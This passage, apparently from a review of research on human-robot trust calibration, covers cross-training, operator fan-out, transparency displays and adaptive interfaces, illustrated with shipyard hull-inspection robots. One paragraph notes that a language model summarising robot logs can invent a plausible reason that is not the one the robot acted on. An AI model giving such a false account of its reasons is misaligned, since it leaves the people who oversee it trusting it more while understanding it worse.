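- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward, a number for how desirable action *a* is in situation *s*.

In this task, the uncertainty comes from the person. After the robot drills the left screw, the next situation depends on which hole the person fills. *T* therefore holds what the robot expects of the person, while the policy it calculates from *T* and *R* is its own role. Training changes both, in a loop:

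1. The designer sets starting values for *R* and *T*, and the robot calculates the policy with the highest total reward, counting later rewards for somewhat less.
2. In the *forward phase*, the person places screws and the robot drills according to its policy. The robot records what the person did after each of its actions and updates *T*.
3. In the *rotation phase*, they switch. The person drills, and the robot places screws at random with the probabilities in *T*, so it imitates the person as it currently understands them. Each time the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, the robot adds a fixed amount *r* to *R*(*s*, *a*).
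4. The robot calculates a new policy, and they return to the forward phase.

To update *T*, the robot counts how often each result followed, and adds these counts to an imaginary sample that stands for the designer's initial guess. Suppose the designer gave *s′* a probability of *p*<sub>0</sub> and treated this guess as worth *k* observations. If the robot has since taken action *a* in situation *s* on *n* occasions, and *s′* followed *m* times, then

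$$T(s,a,s') = \frac{k\,p_0 + m}{k + n}$$

A designer who is confident about how people do the job chooses a large *k*, and the robot then adapts slowly to anyone who does it differently.

### Three rounds with made-up numbers

Suppose a person puts the first screw in the left hole, wants the robot to drill it immediately, and always fills the middle hole next. The robot initially waits instead, because its reward is 1 for waiting and 0 for drilling, and for simplicity it ignores later rewards. It starts with equal probabilities that the person will fill the middle or the right hole next, and this estimate carries the weight of four observations. Each demonstration adds a reward of *r* = 5.

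| After round | What the robot did in the forward phase | Chance of "middle next" if it waits | Chance of "middle next" if it drills | Reward for waiting | Reward for drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Waited | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Drilled | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | Drilled | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 | 15 |

The robot corrects its own behaviour after a single demonstration because *r* = 5 is more than 1. With *r* = 0.4, it would have needed three demonstrations. It learns about the person more slowly. What it saw in the first round doesn't carry over to the second, because *T* has separate entries for what people do after the robot waits and after it drills.

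Nikolaidis and Shah use two measures of how well the person and the robot have come to understand each other. The first is the *entropy rate*, which measures how uncertain the robot is about the person's next move:

$$H = -\sum_{s} \mu(s) \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\log T(s,\pi(s),s')$$

Here *π*(*s*) is the action the person wants from the robot in situation *s*, and *μ*(*s*) is how often that situation occurs. For the one situation in the table, the entropy is 1 bit at the start and after the first round, 0.97 bits after the second and 0.92 bits after the third. It does not fall in the first round because the robot waited, and so learned nothing about how the person responds to drilling.

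The second measure is *similarity*. After training, the person marks on a diagram what the robot should do at each step, and the score is the share of these actions that match the robot's policy. If two of the three drilling actions match, the score is 0.67. The diagram records what the person wants the robot to do, which may differ from what they expect it to do. Someone who wants the robot to drill at once but knows it will wait scores badly on similarity despite having an accurate mental model.

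### Thirty-six people and one robot arm

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT, asked how each preferred to do the job, and chose a starting policy for the robot that clashed with that preference. Everyone trained in a virtual environment with a simulated industrial arm called Abbie. One group switched places with Abbie. The other group always placed the screws and rated each of Abbie's actions as good, neutral or bad, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used these ratings to adjust Abbie's behaviour. Afterwards everyone did the job with the real arm, which used the policy learned from them in training.

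| Measure | Switched places | Rated the robot | People included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.96 | 0.75 | 36 |
| The real robot did its part exactly as I preferred (1–5) | 4.74 | 3.12 | 36 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1–5) | 3.84 | 2.82 | 36 |
| "Abbie is trustworthy" (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.00 | 36 |
| Time with person and robot both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s | 20 |
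| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s | 20 |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s | 20 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, the entropy rate also fell further for those who switched places. The timings come from the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one, since the other preferences would have produced different timings anyway.

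Nikolaidis and Shah report 71% more simultaneous movement and 41% less waiting by the person. The first figure is right, but the person's waiting time was 29% shorter, at 7.19 seconds compared with 10.17. The 41% is how much longer 10.17 seconds is than 7.19.

They suggest that people who had switched places with Abbie may have trusted it more and so felt freer to move while it was moving. Some of the people who had rated Abbie stood back from its arm. But some waited because Abbie had not learned what they wanted, and they would have waited however much they trusted it.

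### Better trust or a better robot?

The same objection applies to the trust ratings, because by the end of training the two groups were working with robots that behaved differently. The robot matched people's preferences 96% of the time in the group that had switched places, compared with 75% in the other group. People would probably rate the better-matched robot higher even if they had never done its job.

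A rough calculation shows that the robot's improvement could account for the whole difference in trust. If 1 on the trust scale stands for 0% and 5 for 100%, the average ratings become 71% and 46%, a gap of 25 points. The gap between the robots was 21 points. The conversion is arbitrary, so it isn't evidence that both groups undertrusted Abbie. But if the robot's improvement does explain the difference, the two groups may have been about equally well calibrated.

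The entropy result has a related weakness. The robot becomes less uncertain about how a person responds to an action only by taking that action, as the first round of the example shows. If Abbie adopted the preferred actions more slowly with the people who rated it, it had fewer chances to observe their responses to those actions. Part of the difference in entropy may therefore reflect how well the robot had learned its own job. Switching places also took slightly longer than giving ratings, and the researchers could not measure the extra time reliably.

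To separate rotation's effect on the person from its effect on the robot, an experimenter could pair people who have the same preference. One switches places with the robot until it has learned the job. The other practises only their own part, then receives a copy of the trained robot. If the first person trusts the robot more, rotation has changed the person. The experimenter could then make both copies fail at the third screw in one run out of four and ask each person how often they expect the failure. The person who had done the drilling might notice the pattern sooner, or might make excuses for a robot they had taught.

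Schroepfer and colleagues propose that people learn what the robots can do, but the algorithm in Nikolaidis and Shah's experiment mainly teaches the robot what a person wants. They point out that switching places also gives the person a chance to adapt. Either kind of learning can bring trust and capability closer together. If an inspector expects the drone to photograph the waterline first, the drone can learn to do so, which makes the inspector's trust correct. But if the inspector expects it to find coating damage on wet plates, learning the inspector's preferences won't help, because the camera can't detect the damage.

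### Learning types of people instead of individuals

Cross-training builds a separate model of each person. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that this takes many rounds and becomes tedious on complex tasks. A team of four people and three robots has 12 human-robot pairs, so even three rounds per pair would take 36 rounds.

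One way to shorten this relies on people's tendency to follow a few main strategies, even when a task allows many. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) starts from recordings of people doing the job together. An algorithm groups the recordings by which action tends to follow which, trying between two and ten groups with a penalty for each extra one. It then works out rewards that would explain how each group behaves. The robot estimates which group a new person belongs to from what they do.

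For example, the robot may start by assigning equal probability to two types of new worker: those who want each screw drilled as soon as it is placed, and those who want to place all the screws first. Suppose 80% of the first type pause after placing a screw, compared with 10% of the second. If the worker pauses, the probability that they belong to the first type rises from 50% to 89%, and the robot starts drilling. The policies this method learned performed about as well as those from a model that an expert had written by hand, and worked better than those from earlier algorithms when people departed from the recorded behaviour.

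This would suit a shipyard where inspectors come and go. But it might also leave people with a worse understanding of the robot, since they no longer do its job, and a person who fits none of the types could find its behaviour baffling. In *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) discuss a different use of the original method. The entropy rate shows how predictable a person is to the robot, so a sudden change could indicate that the person has made a mistake. In the 2013 experiment, the rate differed between people who kept their preference and people who changed it. However, an alert based on such changes couldn't tell a mistake from a good reason to do something new.

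In 2017, Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted another method from human teams, *perturbation training*, in which a person and a robot practise several variations of a task so that they can handle new ones. The aim was good performance, but the method could also help people calibrate their trust, because they would see the robot under more than one set of conditions. An inspector who practised only over dry plates would have no reason to suspect that the drone fails on wet ones.

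### When a robot that does as it is told earns more trust

A robot that always follows a person's preference will sometimes do the job in a worse way. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues describe later experiments in which the robot could also try to change the person's mind. In one, people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles, and the robot rated the right-hand bottle as the better choice. When someone started towards the left-hand bottle, the arm first moved straight ahead to see whether they would change direction. If they did, it guided them to the right-hand bottle, but if they kept steering left, it went left.

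The researchers compared this robot with one that always gave way and one that never did.

| The robot | Performance | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Always followed the person | Lowest | About the same as the robot that adapted to each person |
| Guided people who were willing to adapt, and followed the rest | Higher | About the same as the robot that always followed |
| Always went to the better bottle | Highest, by definition | Lower |

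People trusted the robot that always chose the better bottle less than they trusted the others. If their goal was to do the task well, they undertrusted a capable machine, but if they wanted the left-hand bottle, they were right not to expect the robot to help. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they record what each person was trying to achieve along with the trust rating.

The same problem makes preference learning risky for an inspection team. Suppose a planning program assigns a reward of 2 to sending the crawler to a suspicious wet plate and 1 to sending the drone. During the rotation phase, an inspector who overtrusts the drone sends it instead of the crawler, and the program adds 3 to the reward for that choice. The drone now scores 4, so the program will send it to wet plates from then on. Because the inspector sees the system doing what they would have done, they probably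 trust it more, even though the inspection gets worse. A team using this method would have to protect some choices from the update or show the inspector the results of those choices.

### Taking turns to drive

A person who supervises a moving robot comes closest to rotation by taking over its controls for a time. *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*, by Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn, reports an Australian experiment on this with 11 people and one simulated vehicle on a humanitarian relief mission. The vehicle was supposed to follow a fixed route by itself while the participant looked for dropped supplies. At 12 points it met an obstacle or rough ground and veered off course or stopped. The participant could then drive it by remote control and hand control back. A hidden experimenter drove the vehicle whenever it appeared to be autonomous.

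The vehicle refused to take control back if, for example, the participant had not fully cleared the obstacle. Most refusals came between 5 and 20 minutes into a mission of about 40 minutes, and participants used them to work out what the vehicle could do. One said that after several refusals near sharp bends, they had kept driving until they reached a straight road. People who had many refusals early on were still guessing much later which obstacles the vehicle could handle. Most wanted to be told why it had refused.

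This is useful evidence about how people learn a robot's limits, but it doesn't show that taking turns calibrates trust. The study had no comparison group that only supervised. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire before and after the mission, but the researchers used it to guide their interviews and the paper gives no scores. A person was behind the refusals, so participants may also have been learning that person's habits.

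People seem to have trusted the vehicle less because they took its frequent refusals as a sign that it was less capable. This may have been a mistake. Suppose a vehicle can drive 70 easy stretches with 97% success and 30 hard ones with 50% success. If it accepts them all, it succeeds 83% of the time, but if it refuses the hard ones, it succeeds on 97% of those it accepts. Refusing inconveniences the operator 30 times, but the vehicle then deserves more trust on the stretches it accepts. Training could explain this, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest testing a lesson on how to interpret refusals.

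Taking over can also deprive operators of the evidence they need to judge the robot. When an operator steers around an obstacle, they learn how hard it is for them but don't see how the robot would have done.

### What switching places could mean with many robots

Nobody can swap jobs with a whole fleet the way one person swapped with Abbie, but at least three substitutes exist, and they teach different things.

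The simplest way to switch places is for each person to drive one robot at a time. If four people each spend half an hour on each of three robots, each robot is busy for two hours and each person for an hour and a half, which a shipyard could probably make time for once per project. Driving the crawler would teach an inspector how narrow its camera view is and how easily its sensor loses contact. It would not teach them how its software decides where to go, because the software doesn't make those decisions while they are driving. They may also find the job easy, because people are good at seeing, and conclude that it must be easy for the robot too.

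A better exercise might give people only the information the robot has. An inspector could judge 20 of the drone's photographs without knowing which plates were wet, then compare their answers with the drone's and with the results of a hand inspection. This would show where the drone and the inspector each make mistakes. The exercise takes no flying time, so several people could do it together.

The second substitute is to plan for the whole group in simulation. The person decides which robot goes to which plate, sees the result, and then sees what the planning program would have done. This is the closest equivalent to Nikolaidis and Shah's rotation phase, but the number of possible combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of robots. If each robot can take five actions, three robots have 125 combinations in every situation and ten robots have nearly ten million. Each demonstration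 gives the program information about only one of them. The person would learn how the robots depend on each other, such as why the crawler has to wait for the drone's pictures, but little about how reliable each robot is.

Simulation may also produce a different kind of trust. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared people's comments after working with robots in a virtual world and in the real one. In the virtual world, participants tied their trust to how reliable the robot's alerts were, expressed it more confidently, and described the robot as an assistant. In the real world, they based their trust on being near the robot and watching it, made it conditional, and played down the robot's autonomy. The study drew these themes from participants' comments and did not measure whose trust was more accurate. The findings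 still suggest that a crew trained in simulation should spend some time beside the real robots before relying on what it learned. Nikolaidis and Shah's participants spent time beside a real robot only after their training had ended.

The third substitute is for people to swap posts. An inspector who spends a morning as the operator learns how often two robots need attention at once, and why an operator might not mention that a plate was wet. An operator who has to sign off a section of hull learns which missing details matter. The human-team experiments support this substitute most directly, since they had people learn other people's jobs, and Cannon-Bowers and colleagues recommend rotation for tasks in which people depend heavily on each other. Swapping should also help people judge how far to trust a colleague's opinion of a robot, since they will know how closely that colleague can watch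 it.

The crew would have to swap posts in an exercise, using plates whose condition the trainers already know, because a shipowner cannot let an unqualified person approve a real hull. They would also have to repeat the exercise whenever a software update changed the operator's job.

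## Showing each person the state of the robots

A briefing can go out of date within hours, because a drone's battery has run down or rain has wetted a robot's hull. During a mission, people depend on an interface to show them what each robot is doing now. The interface helps only if they have time to look at it.

### How many robots one person can attend to

The number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time is called *fan-out*. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed estimating it from two times. *Neglect time* (*NT*) is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably when nobody attends to it. *Interaction time* (*IT*) is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard. Then

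$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

Suppose a crawler works well for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of help. Its fan-out is 12/3, or 4, because the operator can help three other crawlers before the first one needs attention again. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) describes the robots as giving leverage to the user's attention.

For a mixed team, it is easier to add up the share of the operator's time that each robot takes, *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*). The crawler takes a quarter. A drone that needs two minutes of help after every four minutes of good work takes a third. Two crawlers and a drone take 83% of the operator's time, and a second drone would bring the total to 117%.

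An overloaded operator has to rely on robots that they may not trust. If an operator runs six of these crawlers and spends three minutes helping each one, every crawler is left alone for 15 minutes at a time. It works well for the first nine minutes and badly for the last six. The operator may know this and distrust every crawler after its ninth minute alone. The log would have the same 15-minute gaps if the operator had time to spare but wrongly believed that a crawler could run that long alone. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could ask each operator how long a crawler can safely run alone, or take three crawlers away and see whether the operator starts coming back sooner.

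The formula also assumes that the operator knows the neglect time. An operator who undertrusts the crawlers, goes back to each one after five minutes and spends three minutes on each visit can handle only two of them instead of four. Poorly calibrated trust can therefore reduce the number of robots a person can run, even if it causes no wrong decisions about their reports.

Robots also lose time waiting for the operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) includes several kinds of waiting in its estimates of how many drones one person can control. One is the wait before the operator notices and understands that a vehicle needs help. This wait alone reduced the predicted capacity by 36%, even in a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions. In the crawler example, an operator who takes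 a minute and a half to notice each problem has an effective interaction time of 4.5 minutes, and fan-out falls from 4 to 3. A display that makes it obvious which robot needs help could recover most of that loss.

This research has not established a fixed number of robots per person. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies widely with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour. Their experiments examined the effects of changing the number of robots during a mission, as happens when one breaks down or joins late.

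Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and they had to name its colour from four options and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, which had 16 people and used 4 to 20 drones, the number of drones stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. After an increase, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a decrease, they generally rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. The differences were modest, and accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change.

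The second study, with 18 people, changed the number of drones by 4 to 16. The pattern in workload was still there for changes of 4 but disappeared for changes of 8 or more. With changes of 8, accuracy fell after every increase and improved after every decrease. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that bigger changes would shift workload further from its usual level, but the ratings were closer to it. They suggest that a large change makes people start afresh mentally, which is possible, but the experiment did not test this separately.

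If small decreases have the same effect in a shipyard, an operator who loses one of several robots may not feel less busy straight away, and a supervisor should wait before giving them extra work. This inference is tentative because the viewers only watched dots on a screen. They did not have to help robots or decide whether to rely on them, and Hunt and colleagues did not measure trust.

### BugWright2's distributed interface

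BugWright2 had to show its robots to people in different places doing different jobs. Its stated objective on CORDIS included a real-time virtual-reality display to help people make decisions. Schroepfer and colleagues describe a web-based system that lets people see the state of all the robots, and request more detail, from any device on the internet or the local network. Users can choose among views designed for different roles and adjust how they see the information. They can use an ordinary screen, virtual reality (a computer-generated scene that surrounds the user) or augmented reality (information overlaid on the real scene).

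*Example Process for Designing a Hybrid User Interface for a Multi-Robot System* (Gründling, Schauffel and colleagues, 2023) describes the design process in two pages. *Navigating Real-World Complexity* (Schroepfer, Gründling and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer account. It describes an interface that draws on a central data distribution system and has features meant to support shared mental models and trust. It also covers lessons from designing for a project with 21 partners.

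Every device draws on the same data, so an operator and an inspector won't disagree merely because one has an older copy. They can still both be wrong if the data is wrong. If the drone's estimate of its position is off by one plate, every device will show damage on plate 41 when it is on plate 40. The interface could at least show how old each item is and how large its error might be.

Augmented reality makes position errors more serious. If a red outline in an inspector's headset has slipped half a metre, the inspector might take the steel inside it for the corroded spot. The same error in a table of coordinates would probably look less convincing. However, a person standing at the hull can see that the steel inside the outline is sound, which somebody at a desk can't do.

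The choice of device may also depend on the task. In *A Hybrid User Interface Combining AR, Desktop, and Mobile Interfaces*, Krieglstein, Kolberg and colleagues (2025) combined a desktop program, a phone and an augmented-reality headset so that people programming an industrial robot could pick the best one for each part of the work. A ship inspector might use a headset to find a plate and a desktop to compare its thickness with last year's.

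Schroepfer and colleagues suggest putting questionnaires into the virtual-reality version to assess trust and mental models during use. People would not have to remember hours later what they had thought, although the questions would interrupt their work. Because the same system holds the robots' reports, the questionnaires could also measure whether trust is justified, which trust questionnaires usually don't do. For example, an inspector could predict how many of the drone's next ten reports will be right, and researchers could compare the prediction with the results once somebody has checked those plates. The roadmap reports no such results for either the questionnaires or the interface.

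### Showing a robot's state, reasons and expectations

Designers who show everyone the robots' current state must still decide how much to show of the reasons behind it. Much of the research on this question starts from *situation awareness*. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) defines this as perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned these three steps into a model of what a machine should show people, called the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. An *agent* here is a robot or program that chooses its own actions. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

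| Level | What the agent shows | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and actions | Photographing plates 30 to 45, battery at 40% |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints on it | Leaving out plate 38 because gusts would push it into the scaffolding |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Likely to finish by 14:20, with about half the reports on wet plates wrong |

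With Level 1 alone, the inspector must already know that wet plates cause errors. Level 2 lets people notice when the drone's reason is bad. For example, an operator who knows that the yard took the scaffolding down at noon can tell the drone to photograph plate 38 after all. Level 3 comes closest to what a person needs for calibrated trust, because it includes an estimate of success in the present conditions. But if the drone displays 90% confidence on wet plates and is right on only 47% of them, Level 3 will lead everyone who reads it to overtrust the drone.

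Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people who managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning agent offered a first and second choice of plan. The participants completed eight missions with Level 1, eight with Levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because the agent had not considered outside information, such as the commander's intentions. A participant who accepted every first choice would have been right five times out of eight, so the researchers had to measure separately whether people accepted good plans and whether they rejected bad ones.

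People made better choices and trusted the agent more as it became more transparent. They took no longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed a higher workload. Earlier studies had found that extra transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses.

The rise in trust is not clear evidence of better calibration. The agent's first choice was wrong equally often at every level, so people could have started out undertrusting it or ended up overtrusting it, and nobody compared their ratings with its 62.5% success rate. Their better choices are stronger evidence, because people who had merely become more trusting would also have accepted more of the bad plans. Seeing the agent's reasons probably helped them notice what it had left out. However, they were judging one planning agent, and learning how much to trust each vehicle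 it directed is a separate problem.

Longer explanations could still overload people in a busier setting. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and propose a display that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when.

Designers can now use language models to write Level 2 explanations, for instance by turning the logs of a drone and two crawlers into a few sentences for the inspector. The inspector could then ask why nobody had measured plate 38 instead of reading three logs. But a language model can produce a plausible reason that isn't the one the robot acted on. If it writes that gusts kept the drone away when the planner had skipped the plate by mistake, the inspector will trust the robots more but have a worse mental model of them. Two people who word the question differently may also get different reasons and stop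 agreeing about what happened. It would help to generate everyone's answers from the same recorded cause and link to the log entry beside the text. To test such explanations, a researcher could include some mistaken robot decisions and see whether people who read the explanations catch more of them than people who see only the logs.

### Two operators and nine robots

When several people give orders to the same robots, each person also needs to know what the others are doing. Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli studied this with 48 students in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021). The students worked in pairs, using a web page to direct nine simulated robots that had eight minutes to push six objects into a goal area.

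If both people sent the same robot to different places, it followed the later command. Someone who could not see their partner's command would see the robot turn around and leave, which would look like a fault. This gives people a reason to distrust robots that are working correctly, a problem that displays for a single operator don't have.

Fourteen of the students tried four versions of the display. The first showed no information from the robots or the partner. The second put labels and arrows above the robots in view, along with the partner's commands. The third used panels at the edge of the screen to list every robot and object, flag faults and keep a log. It also let people lock an object to show that they were dealing with it. The fourth combined the labels and the panels.

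Overall trust was highest with the combined display, followed by the labels, the panels and the version without information. People's ratings of how well they understood what the robots were doing followed the same order. Their scores did not differ significantly between the four versions. Most pairs finished the job before time ran out, so a better display could do little to raise the score. Patel and colleagues also attribute the lack of a difference to learning, because each pair did the task four times.

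All four versions used the same robots, so the display changed people's trust without changing the robots' abilities. People shown no information may have trusted the robots too little, or people shown all of it may have trusted them too much. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it didn't measure how much trust the robots deserved.

Another fourteen students compared talking over a video call, seeing each other's actions through the display, doing both and doing neither. Trust was again highest when they had both. Talking was better for understanding what the partner was doing and why, while the display was better for understanding the robots and predicting what they would do. Scores again did not differ significantly, but the paper gives the same test statistic for them as in the comparison of displays, which may be a copying error. *Direct and Indirect Communication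 in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 18 people that also favoured combining speech with the display.

This division of labour makes sense. Speech can convey an intention that no sensor could have picked up, as when an operator tells the inspector "I'm bringing the drone back". But it is a poor way to keep track of nine robots, and it leaves no record for someone who was not listening.

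### When one person has a worse connection

The remaining 20 students worked with pictures that updated at intervals, as they would over a poor connection. They first did the task alone, with gaps of up to 2.5 seconds between pictures. Two gave up at the longer gaps. They then worked in ten pairs. Each person had either a good connection, with a picture every 0.25 seconds, or a bad one, with one every 2.25 seconds.

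People trusted the system most when both partners had good connections and least when both had bad ones. When only one partner had a bad connection, that person gave significantly lower ratings than the other for overall trust and for the system's competence, predictability, reliability and accuracy, and understood less of what the robots were doing. The two understood each other's intentions and actions about equally well, presumably because the slow pictures did not affect their voice call.

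Two people supervising the same robots at the same time came to trust them differently because their network connections differed. Some loss of trust was reasonable for the person with the bad connection, since a robot could be in trouble for two seconds before that person saw it. The lower competence ratings are harder to justify if people were rating the robots themselves, whose abilities had not changed. A display could help by showing how old each picture is, so that an operator can attribute the delay to the connection and not the robot. In a shipyard, the person under the hull could easily have a worse signal than the supervisor in the office, so a shared source of data would not by itself give them the same view.

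The students also disagreed about how to divide good and bad connections between partners. Ten preferred the good connection for themselves, and five would rather have taken the bad one to spare their partner. Four wanted both people to have the same quality, even if it was bad, so that they could share the work equally. One liked the slow pictures because they left more time to think.

### One view for everyone or a view for each role

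If everyone sees the same screen, nobody can be surprised by information that a colleague had, but each person has more to read. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an interface for one person in charge of a team of robots in an underground search competition. The operator needed access to more than 30 sensor readings and status values for each robot, so three robots would produce over 90. If a person takes one second to read each value and checks them all every five minutes, reading takes up 30% of their time. An inspector who needs only six of the values would spend 2% of their time reading if the screen showed only those six.

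Views designed for each role save that time, but they can make people's mental models diverge. Suppose the drone loses its exact position while it photographs plates 30 to 40. The operator's view shows a navigation warning, while the inspector's view shows eleven reports with plate numbers and no warning. The operator now trusts the drone less and the inspector doesn't, although both have read their screens correctly. Neither has reason to mention the problem, because the operator assumes the inspector saw the warning and the inspector doesn't know there was one.

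Role-specific views work worst when one person has to take over from another. Zhang and colleagues find that unsafe actions by operators of autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An inspector who has seen only coating reports all morning would take over a drone without knowing the state of its battery or the strength of the wind.

A team may also benefit when its members see different information. If the operator watches the flight data while the inspector looks at the photographs, each can catch a fault that the other's screen doesn't show. This helps the team as long as they compare what they have seen.

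Experiments on this conflict are scarce, but Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, came close to testing it. They had 18 people work with a group of robots and compared giving them information about their own tasks, each other's tasks, both, or neither. Results from the later remote experiment favoured giving both. Patel and colleagues report that the advantage of the combined display was less clear when people shared a space with the robots, and suggest that avoiding collisions left them less attention for the screen. That would matter beside a hull, where an inspector has to watch for crawlers and cables.

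These results may not apply to BugWright2, because both people in each pair had the same job. An operator and an inspector differ much more in what they need to know, so showing each of them less information may help more, but it may also make their mental models more likely to diverge.

A reasonable compromise is to give everyone a small common display and let each person add the details their role needs. The common part should contain whatever could change another person's decision. A warning about the drone's position belongs there because it affects whether the inspector can accept a report. The drone's motor temperature belongs there only if it is about to force a landing.

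It should also be easy to open a colleague's view. *Hector UI* (2025) presents an interface for rescue and inspection robots and describes a predecessor that had one screen for planning an inspection and another for supervising it. Both screens were based on the same visualisation program so that users could switch between them seamlessly. An inspector who doubts a report could similarly switch to the operator's view, see that the drone had lost its position, and switch back.

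An experiment could compare the options by giving some teams identical screens, some role-specific screens, and some role-specific screens with a common strip. Halfway through, the drone would begin to misjudge its position, and the first sign would appear in the flight data. Everyone would then estimate how many of the drone's next ten reports would be right. The role-specific screens would have failed if the operator lowered their estimate but the inspector did not. The identical screens would have failed if everyone missed the sign among the other values and nobody lowered their estimate.

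### Displays for swarms

Listing every robot makes little sense for a swarm of fifty. Hunt and colleagues explain that designers often hide the individual robots so that the operator's work doesn't depend on the swarm's size. A heat map, for example, might colour the parts of a hull that the swarm has covered. Such displays can reduce workload, but not everyone prefers them, and operators often still need to look at individual robots to diagnose a fault.

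An operator needs to see the faults that the rest of the swarm cannot make up for. If one of fifty small crawlers stops, its neighbours can cover its share of the plates and the map will fill in a little later, so the operator does not need to know which one stopped. But if a crawler keeps moving and reports every plate as sound, the map will fill in on time with about 2% of it unreliable, and no average or coverage map will reveal this. A better design would have neighbouring crawlers measure some of the same plates and the display mark where their readings disagree, so that the operator sees detail about single robots only when it is needed.

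Operators also need a direct measure of progress, because how a swarm looks can mislead them. In a second study by Miyauchi and colleagues, 16 people each steered one of ten simulated robots while the other nine ran by themselves. The screen labelled the person's robot "You" and circled its communication range, and every robot used lights to show whether it was exploring, sharing the target's location or moving towards it. People earned 50 pence for each round in which the swarm succeeded within a minute.

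Spacing and broadcasting shaped participants' ratings of the swarms' competence and warmth, as they had for the observers in the first study. Taking part did not make people judge the swarms by their speed. The study did not measure trust, but it suggests that a live picture of a swarm is not enough for judging how well it is doing, even for someone with money at stake. A count of the robots that had reached the target, shown next to the number expected by that time, would give the operator a better basis for that judgment.

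## Interfaces and robots that adapt to the operator

A display that shows a robot's reliability helps only if people notice the figure and act on it. An adaptive system also keeps track of the operator, in a loop of three steps:

1. It estimates how much the operator trusts a robot, or how heavy the operator's workload is.
2. It compares that trust with what the robot can do in the present conditions.
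3. If the two don't match, it changes what the display shows, how the robot behaves or how much the robot does by itself.

Suppose it starts to rain while an inspector is accepting every report from the drone, which is right on only 47% of wet plates. The system could treat the run of acceptances as overtrust and respond by showing a warning, sending the drone to a sheltered section or requiring a hand check of each report. Any of these responses would be a nuisance if the inspector had already arranged to check the wet plates by hand that afternoon.

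### Estimating trust during a mission

Questionnaires interrupt people's work, so most adaptive systems infer trust from other signs. Webb and Hunt list several, including how often people intervene, how fast they decide, where they look, how much they sweat, and their heart and brain activity. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which 22 people each searched a large room with two rovers. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the rover they used most. This correlation falls well short of showing that a system could tell when a particular person's trust had dropped.

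All these signs can have other causes. Perkins and colleagues point out that frustration can look like distrust. They propose that a robot should not try to change a person's trust when the robot's own record gives that person no reason for distrust, but they have not yet built a robot that can distinguish frustration from distrust.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, inferred trust from whether people agreed with a robot, and workload from how long they took to respond. In their online game, people searched buildings that might contain gunmen, and a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armour for each one. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. In the model they fitted to 196 people, someone with low trust rejects the robot's advice 99.7% of the time,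 and someone with high trust accepts it 97.9% of the time. The trust estimate therefore reflects little more than the person's latest choice.

That choice can be a poor guide to trust. When the robot recommends light armour, it is wrong 30% of the time, so following the advice takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A person with no other information should therefore wear heavy armour every time. The model would tend to classify this person as trusting the robot when it recommended heavy armour and distrusting it when it recommended light, even though their opinion of the robot never changed. The experiment had no separate measure of trust to reveal such errors.

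Participants in the study by Williams and colleagues reported changes in trust as they supervised the ring of search robots. The researchers fitted models to the first sessions and used them to predict the second. A single model for everybody had a larger worst-case error than models fitted to individuals. Models for groups of similar people did better than the single model, and two of the three also did better than the individual models, which Williams and colleagues suggest had fitted quirks of the first session. Part of the groups' advantage may be due to their smaller size, though, since the worst prediction among the four or so people in the smallest group is likely to be less extreme than the worst among 51.

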